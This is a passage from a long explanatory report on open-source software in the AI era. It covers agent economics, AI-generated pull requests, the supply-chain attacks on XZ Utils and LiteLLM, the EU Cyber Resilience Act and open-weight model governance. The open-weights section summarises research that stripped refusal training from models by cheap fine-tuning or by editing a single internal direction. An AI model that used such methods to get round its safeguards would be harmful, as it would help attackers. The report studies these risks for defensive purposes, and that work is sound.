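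If σ is 3 and the number of shared packages falls by 30% while their average quality stays the same, welfare falls by about 11% (0.7^(1/3) is about 0.89), unless better tools raise u by about 13%. Koren and colleagues prefer a σ of about 1.5, which they took from a study of video games. At that value, the same fall in packages would reduce welfare by 21%, and u would have to rise by 27% to make up for it. The loss could be larger, because open-source packages are probably harder to replace than games.

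### When maintainers earn only from direct users

The paper's main result is that widespread use of AI agents leaves users worse off, even though their tools are better. Developers start fewer projects and share fewer packages, and average quality falls. This result depends on the assumption that maintainers earn only from people who use their software directly, so if 70% of use goes through agents, the reward per user falls by 70%. Agents also make new packages cheaper to develop, but only by about 12%, because most of the cost in the model is human work.

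Koren and colleagues also consider a case in which only professional developers use AI agents. Everyone else still reads the documentation and contacts maintainers, so the reward per user stays the same. The table uses the paper's formulas and preferred values to compare the two cases when agents account for 70% of use.

| Change compared with no AI | Only professionals use agents | Everyone can use agents, and maintainers earn only from direct users |
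|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| What users get from a given package (u) | No change | +49% |
| Users' welfare | +5% | −36% |

When only professionals use coding agents, developers start more projects, but the projects compete for the same users. A package then has to be better to be worth sharing, so the number of shared packages stays the same and their quality rises. Koren and colleagues see this as a short-run case, since AI companies increasingly sell agents to people who are not programmers.

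Maintainers could also find other income. If 70% of use went through agents, developers would start as many projects as before only if the reward per user fell by no more than about 11%. To stay within that limit, either people who use agents would have to bring in 84% as much as direct users do, or 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with the maintainers of the packages their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

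The assumption about income suits a freelance developer whose clients find her through her documentation much better than it suits PyTorch. The companies that employ PyTorch's engineers need it for their own products, whether people or AI tools write the code that uses it. The paper itself cites an estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. Packages that other software installs automatically also have less direct contact with users to lose, since few people ever see them.

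### Tailwind and Stack Overflow

Koren and colleagues' main example of lost contact is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its weekly downloads rose while programmers asked fewer questions about it on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Tailwind's creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down nearly 80%. Revenue fell about twice as much as traffic, so lost visits may not fully explain the drop. Tailwind is also a single case, and the revenue figure is self-reported.

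The evidence from Stack Overflow as a whole is stronger because it includes a comparison group. Researchers compared the site with similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT and estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

Both examples support the idea that people ask AI tools questions they would once have asked in public. In the model, however, the harm comes from developers becoming less willing to share their work, which neither example measures. PyPI's continued growth suggests that this hasn't happened, though hardly anyone uses some of its new packages.

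### More contributions to review

AI tools have also given maintainers more to read. People outside a project usually offer changes through a pull request, a proposal that a maintainer reviews before accepting it into the code. An AI agent can write one in minutes, but a maintainer still has to work out whether it is correct and whether the project needs it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that reviewers' time is a shared resource that poor AI-generated contributions use up.

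Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for this pressure in 294 widely used projects. They predicted 2025 activity from 2023 and 2024 data. Together, the projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than predicted, an increase of 6.8%. The share that maintainers merged was about 1% lower than predicted. For pull requests from people who contributed to a project only once, the share was 18% lower, which implies a drop from roughly 50% to 40%.

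These one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests. The rest came from people who contributed more than once. That group can include experienced developers working faster with AI as well as people who repeatedly send poor changes. The study had no AI-free projects for comparison, so other changes in 2025 could explain part of the difference.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label identified them as "slop", a common term for low-quality AI-generated material. It found 1,786, and the monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026. Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of them and closed half of the rest within about six hours.

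These pull requests all came from 76 projects, and two of those projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, accounted for 42% of them. Many other projects may reject similar work without labelling it, so the true number is probably much higher. The low acceptance rate applies only to work that maintainers had already labelled as bad.

Agents' work as a whole does much better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted 68.2% of agents' pull requests in the best of the four periods it examined. Agents still tend to do worse than people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison of pull requests by the same contributors in the same projects, where maintainers merged fewer of those created with Claude Code than of those written by hand. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Merged, Not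 Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that merging was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

There is less evidence on how much time reviewing takes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human work. Projects merge agents' changes faster than people's, but the time a pull request stays open includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading it.

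### What projects have done about it

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines 67 prominent projects and communities that had rules on AI-generated contributions by February 2026. Forty allowed such contributions under certain conditions, 14 generally prohibited them, and 13 applied their ordinary quality standards whether or not the contributor had used AI. The study included only those with rules, so these numbers don't show how common rules are. Rules were probably still rare, since the study's search of GitHub's 800 most popular repositories found only 37 projects with any.

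Some projects ban AI-generated code more for legal reasons than because of its quality. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, refuse it because its copyright status is unsettled. Other projects require disclosure. The maintainers of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, allow AI only as an assistant and require contributors to declare all use of it. Disclosure helps maintainers decide how closely to review a contribution, but it depends on contributors' honesty. Raskin and colleagues found that only 14% of the pull requests in their study disclosed AI use from the start.

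Rules that require evidence depend less on contributors' honesty. Kornia, an image-processing library, requires contributors to include their test results when they change how the software works. PyTorch requires every pull request to address an existing issue (a recorded problem or request) that is ready for someone to work on. This saves maintainers from reviewing a large change before anyone has agreed that the project needs it.

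Newcomers face the tightest limits. According to Raskin and colleagues, Transformers doesn't allow AI-generated code in a person's first contribution. The project also uses a program that flags new GitHub accounts and accounts that have copied unusually many projects in one day. Genuine beginners often have new accounts too, so a filter like this can turn away people the maintainers would want to keep.

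The makers of tldraw, a tool for building digital whiteboards, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders. Part of the problem had started inside the project. RedMonk reports that its maintainer had been using AI to write issues, and that contributors then gave those issues, including the AI's mistakes, to their own AI tools. He described "AI doing both sides of the work". Among code-hosting sites, Codeberg has banned AI-generated contributions, and GitHub has announced new ways for projects to limit contributions from outsiders.

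Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they were likely to adopt. Of these, 73% chose stricter automatic tests, and 71% would close pull requests with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Only 34% were likely to spread the work by rotating reviewers or involving more of the community, probably because overworked maintainers can switch on a test far more quickly than they can train a new reviewer. Projects find their future maintainers among newcomers, so turning them away saves time now but may leave fewer people to do the work later.

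### Who reports a benefit

The Linux Foundation published two surveys in late 2026 with more favourable results. In the October survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, AI users estimated that they spent about half as much time writing code. But 59% of maintainers also reported more contributions, and respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. The foundation recruited respondents through its own channels and those of partners, including Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the survey. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% figure is an estimate from 111 people rather than a count.

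Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors reported the most strain. They put the share of slop at 31%, 64% said reviews now took longer, and they worried more about burnout than about the quality of contributions. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that three in four maintainers also used AI to check incoming work, and that users estimated it cut their review time by more than 40%. These findings are compatible because a tool can shorten each review while contributors send more work that needs careful checking. Most maintainers said AI made it easier for newcomers to get involved, but more said that newcomers needed extra mentoring than said they needed less.

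In the November survey, 72% of respondents said AI's overall effect was positive and 8% said it was negative. The respondents were 225 founders of commercial open-source companies and business leaders, not a sample of volunteer maintainers. They most often cited higher productivity inside their companies, according to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026).

Many of these companies also have income that Koren and colleagues' main case leaves out. About half run their software for customers as a cloud service and can charge for it whether a person or an agent writes the code that connects to it. Support and other services bring in money for 63% of them, though that income may be less secure because customers can take some of their questions to an AI tool instead.

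## Keeping shared software secure

The people who review contributions to an open-source project often also control what its users install. A supply-chain attack reaches victims through a component they trust and install. In one such campaign in May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including French AI company Mistral's Python package.

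### From a contributor to a user's machine

Someone with commit rights, the power to alter the official code, must accept each change. A build system or a maintainer then turns the code into a release and may sign it. An account with upload rights publishes the release to a registry, and users' computers install it from there, often automatically.

| Step | Weak point | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
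|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining commit rights | A patient attacker can earn them | Several maintainers decide on each promotion | A one-person project has nobody else to ask |
| Reviewing the change | A maintainer may approve their own work | A second person must approve it | An attacker may control both accounts |
| Building and signing | The release may differ from the public code | A separate system builds from the public code and signs the result | Whoever controls that system can have it sign anything |
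| Publishing | A stolen upload password works from any computer | Only the project's release procedure can publish | An attacker who controls the repository can start that procedure |
| Installing | Computers fetch the newest version at once | Users wait a few days or fix the exact version | Urgent repairs arrive late too |

### A helpful stranger at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2024 someone used it to distribute a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how that person gained control of the project.

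Lasse Collin had helped design the file format in the 2000s and was still maintaining the software without pay. In October 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful changes. The following spring, people using two other names complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and urged him to appoint a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that the project was "an unpaid hobby project". The complainers' addresses appeared almost nowhere else on the internet, so both identities were probably invented to put pressure on him.

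By the end of 2022, Tan could change the XZ Utils code directly, and he published his first release in March 2023. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. In February 2024, Tan hid the backdoor among test files that nobody was likely to read closely, then published a release containing an altered file that was missing from the public repository. Release archives often include extra files, so the altered one did not look suspicious.

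Tan broke none of the project's rules. Many projects, including those of the Apache Software Foundation, promote people in much the same way. But Apache projects require a committee vote on each release, whereas XZ Utils had one exhausted volunteer who had come to rely on Tan, the attacker.

Andres Freund, a software engineer with no role in the project, found the backdoor 33 days after the release, while investigating a fault on his own system. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, and Tan was pressing for wider adoption. The day Freund found it, Arch Linux switched to building XZ Utils from the public repository. If every Linux distributor had done this from the start, their copies would have lacked the altered file that put the backdoor into the finished program. Tan could still have tried to hide the backdoor in the repository, but others would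 have been more likely to notice it there.

### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. The company behind it suffered two supply-chain attacks in 2026, and the second succeeded despite safeguards added after the first.

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws, which attackers had compromised. LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy without specifying which version to use. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that testing, scanning and publishing all took place in one shared environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing. The attackers could therefore take the PyPI password and upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM without changing its source code.

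According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded those versions more than 119,000 times in the two hours and 32 minutes before the registry quarantined them. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI has the upload and download records. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with a normal rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

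LiteLLM then began separating the stages of its release system and stopped storing a permanent PyPI password. But in May an employee accidentally published the master key to another system, which ran AI agents. Colleagues noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but did not cancel it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that an attacker used the key on October 10, more than four months later. The agents' system held a credential belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of every repository.

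A LiteLLM release normally needed one authorised engineer to start it and an account locked to a device in the office to approve it. The week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could publish more often, letting one engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials and used one set to start a release and the other to approve it.

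An outside researcher reported the October release 26 minutes after it appeared, compared with 79 minutes for the first report in March. PyPI took about as long to act on the report as it had in March, and quarantined the package after an hour and 43 minutes. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the whole attack back to the key published in May.

Large companies face the same danger. In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents, in about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) reports that both versions came from the package's genuine publishing account, so checking the name or the publisher would not have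 helped.

### What the safeguards can prove

Requiring a second person to review each change works only if the two people, and their accounts, are independent. LiteLLM's office device added some independence because a thief could not copy it over the internet. The device might have stopped the October attack, although someone with an owner's rights could perhaps have changed the rule. Projects therefore need to have few owners and cancel leaked keys quickly. Security grants can help with such routine work. GitHub reports that projects in its funding programme found and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys.

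Trusted publishing removes the permanent upload password that attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. It works in four steps:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which release procedure may publish the package.
2. When the procedure runs, the hosting service, such as GitHub, gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI compares the statement with the maintainer's instructions and issues a password that soon expires.
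4. The procedure uploads the release, usually with an attestation, a signed record of where the release came from.

Mozilla.ai, which makes a rival to LiteLLM called any-llm, uses trusted publishing, and none of its maintainers holds a PyPI password. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post on its blog, overstates the protection when it says that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing by October, and an attacker who had taken over its repository published through the approved release procedure.

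A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a project's own system can sign malicious code. LiteLLM says that its release system "built, signed and published" the October version. In March, by contrast, the attackers bypassed that system. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, users who checked for them could have noticed that one was missing. Since November the company has signed releases without a stored key, so attackers no longer have a key to steal, but they could still take over the signing system.

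Users can protect themselves by delaying updates, for example by setting pip and uv to ignore any version less than three days old. A three-day delay would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases but not the one from XZ Utils, which went undetected for a month. Delay also holds back fixes for known flaws, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner that lets security updates through. Thirteen users reported the March attack to PyPI. If everyone waited three days, the registry would depend more on researchers who examine new packages without using them for real work.

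### A file format with no instructions to run

Safetensors, a format for storing model weights, removes a security risk without relying on anyone to be vigilant. Files in the older pickle format can run code when loaded, because pickle can save almost any Python object, including ones that need instructions to rebuild. A malicious author can add an instruction to run a harmful command, so someone who downloads a model could lose control of their computer just by loading the file.

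The description at the start of a safetensors file lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers in the file, and the format has no way to specify a command to run. An entry might, for example, describe a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of numbers and give its start and end positions.

LiteLLM's staff could relax their approval rule in a busy week, but at a company that accepts only safetensors files, skipping a check can't make those files run code. This protection depends on model publishers using the format, because if a popular model is available only as a pickle file, people who want it will be tempted to accept the risk.

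White's slides make the rather broad claim that safetensors minimises risks "associated with model architectures and execution". The format does not check how a model's weights make it behave, so an attacker could still distribute a model trained to give harmful answers. Some models also require users to run separate Python code, which safetensors does not make safe.

### When AI finds the flaws

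AI tools have also changed how maintainers learn about accidental flaws. Many projects used to pay outsiders a bug bounty, a reward for each genuine security flaw they reported. curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 because the share of reports that proved genuine had fallen from over 15% to below 5%. Many of the reports were AI-generated and wrong, and maintainers have the same problem with AI-written code contributions.

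GitHub kept its own bounty but split it into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). LiteLLM started a bounty after the March attack, paying only for the two most serious classes of flaw. One report led it to fix a flaw in how the software checked users' access keys. Paying only for serious flaws gives people less reason to send guesses, but someone still has to read the reports that arrive.

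In its guide to handling vulnerability reports, OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, recommends that maintainers publish a security policy, provide a private way to report flaws and decide in advance who will respond. The responders should acknowledge a report, check whether the flaw is real, prepare the fix in private, agree on a publication date with the reporter and then release the fix with a public notice. More projects now have a private reporting channel. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, found that researchers were using it on a record scale. A private channel keeps details from attackers but doesn't reduce the number of poor reports.

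GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot, Codename MDASH, to check AI findings before maintainers saw them. It reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed by hand that each flaw was real and worked out how to repair it, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

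By November 15, maintainers had repaired 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those repairs had reached an official release. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At half an hour each, 2,000 unchecked findings would take 1,000 hours to read, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 flaws. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and repairs depended on maintainers' limited time.

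These are good results, though the pilot had no comparison group and all six projects had already received money and training from a GitHub security fund. Microsoft announced a new security model at the same time, so it had a product to promote. The method takes a lot of skilled labour. The team spent an average of two days per project on manual checks, while the Linux Foundation hopes its grant programme will help hundreds of thousands of projects. At two days each, 100,000 projects would take one team about 900 working years.

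Microsoft researchers used the same system on the Linux kernel, with somewhat similar results. They sent 59 reports, and kernel maintainers had merged 38 repairs as of *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). Thirty-three of the flaws received a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw.

The gap between repairing a flaw and releasing the repair has become more dangerous. Once the repaired code is public, an attacker can study it to find the original flaw. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into a working attack. He concludes that keeping a flaw secret for weeks now offers less protection and that projects must release repairs faster (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). LiteLLM responded by opening a private registry, where it supplies repairs for its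 worst flaws before publishing them. Organisations with access get time to update, but everyone else stays exposed for longer if an attacker already knows about the flaw.

### The EU's category for stewards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in late 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, the companies that place a product on the market under their own name. It also created a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward".

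A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that keeps particular open-source software viable and whose purposes include giving it sustained support. The software must be intended for commercial use. Support can mean hosting the code, managing the project or steering its development. The Linux, Apache and Python foundations seem to fit this description. A company can also be a steward of software that it publishes but does not sell. The category covers only legal entities, so it excludes individuals.

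Lasse Collin would therefore have had no duties as a steward, and XZ Utils had no supporting organisation to which they would have applied. The law reaches such projects through the companies that use them. A manufacturer must take care when it builds someone else's component, even a free one, into its product. If it finds a flaw in the component, it must tell whoever maintains it, and if it writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation.

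| | Open-source software steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Has a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws | Designs the product to meet the law's security requirements and assesses its risks |
| Proof | Gives authorities its documents on request | Completes a conformity assessment and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance |
| Updates | No fixed support period | Handles flaws for at least five years in most cases |
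| Reporting | Reports within the limits of its own involvement | Reports every exploited flaw and severe security incident affecting its product |
| Fines | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Manufacturers must report a flaw when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They notify a national computer-security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared online platform. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available. For a severe incident, such as a break-in to the system that builds a manufacturer's releases, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice.

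A steward has to report exploited flaws only to the extent that it helps develop the software. It must also report severe incidents that affect systems it provides for development, and warn affected users. For example, a foundation would probably have to report an attack that took over its build servers, but it might not have to report one in which attackers stole a password from a volunteer's own laptop and used it elsewhere.

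The reporting duties took effect for manufacturers on September 11, 2026, and most other duties follow on December 11, 2027. The article that extends reporting to stewards takes effect on the later date, so on a literal reading stewards don't have to report until then, though a cautious foundation would be ready to report now. Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure, but they can't fine the steward.

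### What the foundations objected to

The European Commission's first draft, from September 2022, had no category for stewards. It exempted open-source software developed outside "commercial activity" but defined that activity broadly enough to worry foundations. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations warned in an open letter that the law could discourage open-source development. The Python Software Foundation feared that it might be liable for any product containing Python code, even though it earned nothing from those products. It asked legislators to place responsibility on whoever sells the finished product.

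Legislators largely accepted this. Under the final text, hosting software in a package registry does not in itself place it on the market. A nonprofit's development work does not count as commercial if the organisation must spend all its earnings, after costs, on nonprofit aims. The nondistribution constraint thus helps a foundation avoid being classed as a manufacturer even if it sells some services, as the Python Software Foundation does.

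A European Parliament draft would have treated some projects as commercial because they received regular company donations or because company employees controlled the code. That could have covered much of the software AI companies share, since their employees write so much of it. Under the final text, a project is not commercial merely because manufacturers donate to it or contribute code.

Debian's developers voted in December 2023 for a statement asking for a wider exemption. They argued that volunteers could not reliably separate commercial from non-commercial work, and that reporting flaws within 24 hours could expose those flaws before a fix existed. Legislators kept the deadline but allowed the national team that receives a report to delay passing it on to other countries for a good security reason. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the authorities still hold information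 about unfixed flaws that attackers would want.

Even foundations that never face a fine may carry a burden, because thousands of manufacturers must check the same components and each may send the maintainers its own questionnaire. The law lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which one security assessment can serve many manufacturers. In April 2024 seven foundations, including Apache, Eclipse, Python and Rust, began working on common security specifications to reduce the same duplication. A shared assessment could save a great deal of work, but the law does not require the companies that benefit to pay for it.

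### Who pays for damage

New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can presume some of this in difficult cases.

The rules exempt open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's library into a household robot and a defect in the library makes the robot injure someone, the company can be liable and the volunteer is not. A company loses the exemption if it charges for open-source software. It also loses it if it supplies the software in return for personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. (The EU's AI Act has separate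 exemptions for open models.)

Under these rules, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A business that installed one of the malicious LiteLLM releases and lost its customers' passwords could not recover its costs this way. It would have to rely on its contracts or national law, and open-source licences usually disclaim as much liability as the law allows.

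## Open model weights: what can be governed after release

When maintainers fix a flaw in PyTorch, they publish a new version, and users who want the fix install it. The publisher of an open-weight model can also release a better version but cannot take back the old one. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the WizardLM-2 family of language models, then withdrew them within about a day because the team had forgotten to test them for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights, and copies soon appeared elsewhere.

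Old versions of both software and open models remain available after an update. A software flaw mostly endangers the software's own users, so they have good reason to update, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack will keep whichever version provides it.

Faults are also harder to find in a model than in conventional software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, contrasts AI models with the Linux kernel in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. People wrote the kernel's source code, and anyone can read it and rebuild the kernel from it. A language model's behaviour comes from training, often unpredictably, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and pick out the ones that cause a bad answer.

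Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this training. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did so with Meta's Llama 2-Chat through further training that cost less than $200, after which the largest version refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The following year, Arditi and colleagues showed that further training was unnecessary. In 13 open models, refusal depended on a single pattern of internal activity, which they could remove by editing the weights, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

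A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's computer.

### What a publisher can still control

A publisher has the most control before release, when it can test both how the model behaves as published and what an attacker could turn it into. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks. The result was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" risk level. Such a test measures what attackers can do with current methods, but the weights will still be available when better ones appear.

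Publishers can also give a few partners early access. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face shared an unfinished version of its SmolLM model with start-ups, whose feedback helped shape the final version. But partners who receive the weights can leak them. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. Letting testers use the model on the publisher's own servers avoids this risk.

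Filtering the training data has produced the most durable protection so far. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen. Filtering did not weaken their unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering is also likely to work less well against cyberattacks, because attackers need much of the same knowledge that programmers use to write and repair ordinary software.

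After release, a publisher can still govern a model through its licence, but this mainly restrains people who choose to comply. Meta's Llama licence requires the largest users to obtain separate permission and developers to keep the Llama name on models they derive from Llama. An engineer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply for a licence because he was in mainland China. Yet Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military use.

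Hosting sites can remove a model or ask users to register before downloading it. Either step could affect many people, since 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere. Documenting a model's tests and known weaknesses helps careful users but doesn't stop malicious ones.

For open weights, a successor model is the closest thing to a software update. Research cited by Linåker and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move on to a newer one. A safer successor can therefore draw most users away from a faulty model if it is also better at their work.

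### What counts as an open model

Publishers use "open" for anything from bare weights to a complete record of how they made a model. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which gives everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To qualify, a developer must release three things:

- the weights, on terms the OSI approves
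- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The developer must describe all the data it used but does not have to release all of it. It must also list what is publicly available and say where to obtain the rest, including data for sale. For data it cannot share, such as patient records, the description should be detailed enough for a hospital to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. In its published answers, the OSI goes further than the definition's text and says developers must share any data they legally can.

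The OSI argues that training data is not equivalent to source code. A programmer changes a program by editing its source, whereas a developer can change a model by training its existing weights further. The volunteers who helped draft the definition rated the training and data-processing code as more important for changing a model than the original data. The OSI also says that requiring developers to release all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because privacy and copyright laws often allow them to train on data but not to redistribute it.

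Many free-software advocates consider the OSI's definition of open source AI too weak. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argues that the training data is the source code because developers use it to program a neural network. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objects that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training set. He would have preferred the OSI to publish recommendations and wait, perhaps a decade, before settling on a definition. A 2025 proposal to Debian's developers set a stricter standard than the OSI's.

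The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, also wants free training data and the ability to retrain a model from scratch, according to slides by Kooyman. FOSS Force (2025) reported that the FSF would call a medical model nonfree if its developers withheld patients' data, but might consider its use excusable if it helped to diagnose disease.

Kühn says the OSI rejected a stricter rule because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. A stricter definition would have excluded many models, but not OLMo, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, which passed the OSI's trial assessment and comes with its training data. The two sides are partly defending different uses of openness. A company that wants a model to answer questions in Thai can manage with the weights and the training code, but a researcher who wants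 to know where a model's bias came from needs the data.

Other critics object to having a single definition at all. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) reported that Meta rejected the OSI's version. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral had all failed the trial assessment, and the OSI maintains in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Meta misuses the term "open source". Meta had an obvious interest in a looser standard, but a product manager at the security company Endor Labs also had reservations, because a model has so many separate parts, according to The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition What the Critics Say* (2024). In June 2026 the G7's digital ministers explicitly rejected a simple division into open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

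*The Model Openness Framework* (Linux Foundation, 2024) lists 17 components of a release and grades models into three classes according to which ones the developer provides.

| Standard | Weights | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Class III, "Open Model" | Final version | Model architecture | A short description, called a data card |
| Framework Class II, "Open Tooling" | Final version | Also training, testing and running the model | A data card |
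| OSI definition | Final version | Training and running the model, and processing the data | A description detailed enough to build an equivalent system |
| Framework Class I, "Open Science" | Final version and key intermediate ones | Everything in Class II, and processing the data | The data itself, under any licence |

A Class III model would fail the OSI's test because it can come without training code. Class I requires more data than the OSI does, but a developer can publish that data under a restrictive licence, so others may be able to inspect it but not reuse it. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) favours grades of this kind. It would have reserved the name "open source" for models with open data and used another name for those that meet only the OSI's definition.

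Both standards exclude licences that ban particular uses, such as "Responsible AI" licences that forbid surveillance and crime prediction. Slashdot reported that the FSF's licensing manager, in a blog post, called Responsible AI licences unethical as well as nonfree. A publisher must therefore choose between the open-source label and one of the few controls that last beyond release. Since licences do little to stop determined attackers, giving up that control may reduce safety less than it seems.

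Ordinary software licences also fit models poorly, because they contain few or no terms covering weights and data. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data together. In *For Approval*, its request for OSI approval of the licence, the Linux Foundation said that researchers had struggled to tell which licence applied to which part of a release. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May that NVIDIA plans to use OpenMDW version 1.1 for future releases in four families of open models.

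### Why one organisation usually controls each model

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, and found five ways of running a project. To choose the projects, they started with widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, then added community projects that this search had missed.

| Who runs it | Examples | Who decides |
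|---|---|---|
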